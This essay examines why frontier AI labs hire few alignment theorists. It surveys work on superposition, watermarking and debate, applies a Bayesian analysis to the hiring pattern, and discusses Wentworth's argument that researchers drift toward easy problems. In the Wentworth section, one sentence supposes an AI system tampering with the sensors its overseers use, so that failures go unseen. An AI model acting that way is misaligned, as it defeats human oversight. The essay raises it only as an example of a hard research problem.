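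Anthropic's best-known theoretical work is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. It explains how a network can store more features, such as "this text is in French", than it has dimensions. For example, a network with two dimensions can represent five features as arrows evenly spaced around a circle. When one feature is active, the two neighbouring arrows also register a weak signal. The network can remove these weak signals by subtracting a fixed amount from every reading and setting negative results to zero, so that only the active feature registers.

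If two features are active at once, the readings interfere and the network makes mistakes, so superposition works well for features that rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked this out using mathematics and experiments on very small networks. The theory lasted because experimenters at the same company could use it. Anthropic's interpretability team trained other networks to separate the overlapping features, and by 2024 it had extracted millions of features from a version of Claude.

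OpenAI's most prominent theorist was Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who was already famous when he took leave from the University of Texas at Austin in 2022. OpenAI asked him to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He planned to stay for a year but stayed for about two, working mostly from Texas.

His main result was a way to watermark a model's text. A language model gives each possible next word fragment i a probability pᵢ. Aaronson's method uses a secret key and the last few fragments to compute a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each option, then picks the option with the largest value of

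rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

To someone without the key, the rᵢ look random and each fragment still appears with its usual probability, so the text should be no worse. Someone with the key can recompute the rᵢ and see that the chosen fragments have unusually high values.

An OpenAI engineer built a working version of the watermark, but OpenAI had not released it when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on it in August 2024. Paraphrasing can remove the watermark, and OpenAI worried that some users would leave. Watermarking helps people detect AI-written text but does little to make a model pursue the right goals. Even an eminent theorist with a broad brief thus ended up known mainly for a product feature that OpenAI did not use.

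### Grants to outside researchers

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team announced $10 million in grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship. The team was most interested in interpretability, in using AI to help supervise AI, and in how strong models generalise from weak supervision. A theorist could work on any of these, but the team reserved none of the money for theory. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

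OpenAI's clearest support for outside theory is its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) grant in February 2026 to The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, so OpenAI provided about a fifth. Anthropic has backed the fund since it launched in July 2025. The list of backers also includes Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, but not Google DeepMind.

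More than 800 teams applied, and 60 received between £50,000 and £1 million each, averaging about £450,000. AISI has not said how much of the money went to theory, but its priorities favoured theorists much more than the labs' hiring does. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the research areas from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. One of the fund's advisers is Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent the interactive proofs that debate theory draws on.

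The three funded projects that AISI describes all combine theory with more practical work. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design incentives and memory for AI systems. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training algorithm, based on ideas from physics, whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses.

OpenAI explains the grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which says that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but that they "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other kinds of useful research. OpenAI wants outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, in case today's methods stop working as AI advances. The grant gave OpenAI no say in which projects AISI chose.

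This is the best direct evidence that comparative advantage affects what a lab pays for. A company that expected theory to be worthless would have little reason to fund it elsewhere, though OpenAI may also have wanted to look generous or please the British government. The sum is large for this small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the fund launched.

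The money may not last, however. UK AISI had said that applications would reopen in summer 2026, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year. A theorist with a one-off grant has to find another job when the grant ends.

### What the cases have in common

| Work | Practical use | Who did it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Training models on tasks people can't judge | Research staff at OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Continues, partly with public money |
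| Causal incentives | Removing bad incentives from training | Google DeepMind staff and university co-authors | Led to a training method |
| Superposition | Reading a network's internals | Anthropic's interpretability team | Became a large experimental programme |
| Watermarking | Detecting AI-written text | An eminent visitor to OpenAI | He left after about two years |

All four lines of work were fairly clearly connected to a model the lab might train or sell, which fits the explanations based on product incentives and on doubts about ideal agents. Neither the incentives nor the doubts seem to rule out abstract mathematics, since the theorems on debate are as abstract as most of MIRI's.

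Fame mattered less, since Aaronson was the only one of these researchers whom a lab recruited as a celebrated theorist, and his work had the least lasting effect inside the company. The others mostly worked in research groups alongside experimenters. They were not on product teams, and no lab seems to have given them a separate theory department.

The work on superposition lasted because a whole team adopted it. Debate theory depended more on a few people and largely moved with them when they changed employers. These are only the public cases, and labs may have hired other theorists who produced nothing they wanted to publish or who quietly switched to experiments.

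### Agent foundations in the narrow sense

There is no public evidence that any of the three labs has set up a team or made a grant specifically for the kind of agent foundations research MIRI did on embedded agents, logical uncertainty and agents that reason about themselves.

Google DeepMind has come closest to purely theoretical alignment research. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues there, defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A thermostat's designer would have wired it differently if turning on the heating made the room colder, so whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the analysis includes its design process. Kenton and colleagues were studying what agency is, but they used causal diagrams and wanted a test that could apply to real systems.

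OpenAI and Anthropic might also have paid for some agent foundations research through The Alignment Project. The fund did not list agent foundations among its theoretical priorities, though a proposal could have qualified under game theory or learning theory. Resolution does name agent foundations as an area of interest, and expects that some ideas from the field could improve the oversight of language models.

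## Whether the hiring pattern is evidence about the value of theory

Frontier labs hire few theorists. When an informed employer hires few researchers of some kind, that is usually some evidence against the value of their work. The strength of that evidence depends on the employer's other reasons for not hiring them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after learning something new, can take these reasons into account.

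### What the pattern does to a belief

Let V be the claim that theory is valuable, meaning that more good theorists would noticeably improve the chances of making advanced AI safe. Let F be the fact that labs hire few of them. By Bayes' rule,

P(V | F) = P(F | V)P(V) / [P(F | V)P(V) + P(F | not V)P(not V)]

where P(V | F) is the probability of V once one knows F.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that theory is valuable. An employer with no distorting incentives might hire few theorists with probability 0.3 if theory were valuable, because of bad judgement or a lack of candidates, and with probability 0.95 if it were not. Learning that this employer hires few theorists then lowers the person's belief that theory is valuable from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.475), or 24%.

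But labs do have such incentives. Their access to models favours experimenters, slow work is hard to judge, product and regulatory work is urgent, deadlines seem close, and a company keeps little of the benefit of a theorem. If these incentives raise the 0.3 to 0.8, the same person's belief falls only to 46%. The table covers other starting points.

| Belief in theory beforehand | Afterwards, with no distortion (0.3) | Afterwards, with distortion (0.8) |
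|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 17% |
| 50% | 24% | 46% |
| 80% | 56% | 77% |

The dispute over the hiring pattern is mostly about whether the probability that labs would hire this way even if theory were valuable is closer to 0.3 or 0.8. Few people would dispute the 0.95 probability that they would hire this way if theory weren't valuable, since a lab with no use for theory has little reason to pay for it. People's starting beliefs about the value of theory vary widely, but they come from opinions of the research, not from the hiring. The 0.8 figure is a strong claim because it means that incentives would deter five out of every seven employers that would otherwise have hired more theorists.

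Some explanations of the hiring pattern don't support a higher estimate of theory's value. A manager who rejects a decision theorist because trained networks seem nothing like ideal agents is judging the theory itself, which is the judgement an outsider hopes to learn about. Short deadlines are a mixed case, because a theorem that arrives too late is worth less. But a lab that can't profit from theory, or can't tell good theory from bad, might reject theorists even if their work was valuable.

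The calculation also has to be done separately for each strand of theory. Google DeepMind has employed debate theorists for years, so its hiring is a much weaker reason to doubt the value of debate theory than the value of agent foundations.

### The case for trusting the labs' judgement

Lab staff know the newest models better than anyone else and have seen which ideas helped in practice. Many of them also worry about catastrophic risk. If they thought hiring a few more theorists would make a disaster less likely, some would presumably push for it even if the company gained nothing.

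Employers outside the labs have similar preferences. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff most wanted Iterators, followed by machine-learning engineers. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers more than Iterators. Iterators also came first in independent research, though yams and colleagues inferred this from funders' preference for established directions. Even universities mainly needed Iterators, though they were also interested in Connectors.

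None of these employers sells a chatbot, so their hiring preferences could be stronger evidence than the labs'. Suppose someone whose belief has fallen to 46% learns that an employer with no distorting incentives has independently chosen to hire few theorists too. With the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.95, that person's belief falls further, to 21%.

However, outside employers may not deserve that much weight, because, like the labs, they were describing their next few hires rather than what the field lacks. Despite the demand for Iterators, MATS suggested in its 2025 report that training people to set research agendas might have higher expected value than training more people to work on existing ones.

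Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Open Philanthropy, reached a view close to the labs' without working at one. She wrote in an online discussion that the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover is empirical, measured by either hours of work or credit for the result. Among researchers who share her view of the problem, she tends to be more excited about those who run experiments.

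Cotra credits early theorists with ideas that drew attention to the problem, such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. She thinks attempts at solutions, such as logical induction and the study of embedded agents, have been much less valuable. Among theoretical research, she is mainly excited about the Alignment Research Center's work, and she pointed out that its founder, Paul Christiano, is her husband.

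She also explained why useful experiments can look dull to outsiders. A paper on AI systems that criticise each other's answers may contain no deep insight, but a lab that does the work gets better at a technique it may need later. This gives labs in particular a good reason to run experiments.

Someone replied that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment outside efforts to make models more transparent. Cotra agreed that there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it did not share her view of the problem.

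Her view is also compatible with hiring more theorists. If theory deserved even a tenth of the eventual credit, a field where theorists were 2% of the staff might well have too few. Another theorist similarly argues that experiments are valuable but already popular, so an extra researcher would achieve more by working on theory.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay that criticises Christiano's mathematical research, argues from the history of deep learning. Nearly all progress in that field has been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and the essay predicts the same for alignment. This history is an imperfect guide, because engineers can usually see whether a hack has made a model more capable, but it is harder to check whether a hack that makes a model look safe has worked.

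### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

The theorist John Wentworth thinks the popularity of a research topic is very weak evidence of its value. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke, who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and soon has some small results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something but hard to measure whether he has made AI safer.

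A difference in how many people continue each year can change what a field works on. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year half of the first group and 90% of the second continue. After three years, about six people are still working on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. About 85% of those who remain work on easy problems, although nobody has compared the value of the easy problems with that of the hard ones.

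Wentworth applies the same idea to the labs. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build AGI consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The executive can stretch the other's views into a case for racing, so those views become the company's official position. Researchers who accept that position will fit in best.

Wentworth also thinks many people turn away from hard problems before a funder could reward them for doing so. A researcher might notice that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that they would never learn of a failure. She sees no way to start on the problem, so she goes back to something easier and justifies the choice later. One justification he lists is that work on near-term AI will help produce systems that can solve the harder problems, which is much like the labs'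 plan to automate alignment research.

If Wentworth is right about selection, labs would hire few people to work on hard theoretical problems whether or not the work was valuable. Both probabilities in the calculation would be close to 1, so the hiring pattern would be almost no evidence about the value of theory. This would remove an argument against theory, but it wouldn't show that theory is valuable. Wentworth says that, under his model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

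His argument also doesn't neatly separate theorists from experimenters. His example of an easy problem is debate, which has produced some of the most abstract theorems in alignment. He says that people other than theorists also make progress on hard problems. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he adds that interpretability would plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is mostly experimental, and the labs hire many people to do it.

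### Replies to Wentworth

Leo Gao of OpenAI accepted that much alignment research tackles problems because they are easy rather than important, but he objected to writing off the whole field. He compared Wentworth with critics who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers and thought that improving them was not progress toward real intelligence. Those critics were right about many of the networks' weaknesses, but the networks turned out to be major progress. Gao argued that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that some people still do good work.

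He uses the analogy to warn against inferring from bad incentives that the labs' experiments are useless. But the history of neural networks also gives theorists some encouragement. According to the same discussion, many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on scaling laws when it came out. If researchers overlooked those, a theory's unpopularity is weak evidence that it is wrong.

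Another reply, a later review of Wentworth's essay, defends working on easy problems, calling much of what he criticises "correct prioritization by tractability". If one problem is ten times as important as another but progress on it is 100 times less likely, a researcher should usually choose the less important one. This is sensible if people can estimate those chances. Wentworth worries that they judge progress by whatever is easiest to see, and that a small result may bring them no closer to solving the problem that matters.

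Alice's decision to stop was not clearly correct either. One commenter pointed out that no theorem rules out a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, and that people sometimes give up on an approach at the first serious obstacle. A field that loses researchers like Alice this way could underrate hard problems for reasons unrelated to a lab's products.

Wentworth gives no data on how often researchers switch topics or why. He assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and admits that he is speculating about what researchers are thinking. His model of selection is plausible without those assumptions, but his account of people flinching from hard problems is much harder to test.

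### How independent the judgements are

Three labs reaching the same conclusion independently would be much stronger evidence than one lab reaching it. With the undistorted probabilities of 0.3 and 0.95, three independent decisions would lower a belief in theory from 50% to about 3%. If two of the labs had copied the third, the belief should fall only to 24%. Agreement among small organisations and funders likewise counts for less if they learned their preferences from the same people.

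There are good reasons to think they partly did. Wentworth says that the main way into alignment research in recent years has been through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many newcomers then train at MATS, which favours Iterators and was partly funded by Open Philanthropy. As examples of the established directions that funders preferred, yams and colleagues give Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals and the agendas of MATS mentors.

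A physics doctoral student who replied to Wentworth described how this affects people from other fields. The student wanted to help with alignment and was happy to assist a more ambitious theorist for little pay, but the only route they knew was to apply to MATS. They thought that would likely lead them to work on easy problems instead of important ones.

One organisation's failure may also have influenced many people at once. A commenter whom MIRI had once supported thought that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people decided that any similar research was doomed. The commenter blamed some of MIRI's trouble on poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research, which are not flaws in agent foundations as a subject.

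But people can also agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Everyone in the field watched language models improve through experiments, and it would be odd if this had not changed their minds. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the ILIAD conference on alignment theory that Wentworth praised, believes mathematical approaches are neglected and could be crucial. But he also thinks that in many possible futures theory comes too late and mainstream methods succeed, and that theory will eventually produce results by engaging with ordinary experimental work.

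### Theorists who refuse to work at labs

Labs can only hire people who are willing to join them. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that safety researchers should stay away from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, ways of inspecting and aligning models help companies turn more capable systems into products, and managers can order safety researchers to do work they never agreed to do. He also thinks that appearing serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians.

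80,000 Hours, which lists lab jobs on its careers site, disagreed. It thinks that a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some people. Another reply was that if a worried researcher turned down a post, someone less worried would take it. Commenters on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* had a similar argument about OpenAI. One thought that the fewer safety-minded people wanted to work there, the stronger the case for any one of them to join. Another answered that junior staff could change almost nothing and that the company could point to them when criticized.

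These arguments concern safety researchers in general. Theorists might refuse lab jobs more often than experimenters, because someone who thinks tests can't show that a powerful model is safe has reason both to prefer theory and to object to building the model. Nobody seems to have measured this.

Refusals alone could explain the pattern only if they were very common. Suppose ten out of every 100 qualified candidates were theorists. If half of those theorists refused to work at labs, theorists would still make up about 5% of the available candidates. Their share would fall to 1% only if roughly nine in ten refused. People with Ellen's objections would be glad to work outside the labs, but theorists are rare there too.

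Self-selection weakens the argument that lab staff know best. If people who consider theory essential mostly stay away from the labs, the staff will tend to agree that experiments matter more. Some of that agreement will come from what they have learned about AI models, and some from who was willing to take the job. Ellen adds that it is hard to keep an independent view while working long hours among colleagues paid by the same company.

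### What would distinguish the two readings

The most useful evidence would come from employers that have no product to sell, can wait for results, and have experts who can judge theory. The labs' preference would look more like sound judgement if these employers looked closely at good theoretical proposals and still chose experiments, and more like the result of commercial pressure if they funded much more theory than the labs do.

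The Alignment Project comes closest, although companies provide some of its money. Its choices may also reflect the interests of Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the fund launched. To tell a lack of good proposals from a lack of interest, it would help to know how much money went to theory, what share of applications were theoretical and how those applications scored.

The choices of researchers who leave labs are also evidence, because these researchers know the models but no longer answer to the company. Of the three people who proposed AI debate at OpenAI, Christiano founded a theoretical research organisation, Irving eventually co-founded Resolution, which combines theory with experiments, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which hires mostly experimenters. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but a survey of everyone who has left a lab's safety team might show whether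 they tend to take up theory once they are free to choose.

A funder could run a more direct test by offering to pay for several theorists to work at a lab for five years. The lab would then have little reason to refuse because of their salaries or the small profit it could make from their theorems. If it still refused, it would probably be because it doubted the work or had too few people to supervise it. A lab might accept free staff for the publicity, so whether it kept them at its own expense afterwards would be better evidence than whether it accepted them.

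The labs' hiring may also change as AI takes over more experimental work. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses why Iterators have been in such demand and why that is starting to change as coding agents make the engineering easier. If labs have passed over theorists mainly because they had a backlog of experiments, they should hire more theorists as the backlog shrinks. If their managers think theory is worth little, they should need fewer Iterators without wanting more theorists.

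An increase in theoretical hiring would be better evidence about the value of theory than the lack of an increase. A lab that came to value theory highly might have AI systems produce the proofs instead of recruiting mathematicians. A shortage of chips might also keep its backlog of experiments long even after AI had taken over the coding. It would therefore help to know how much computing power labs spend on alignment theory, and whether anyone there has the job of deciding which theorems to look for.
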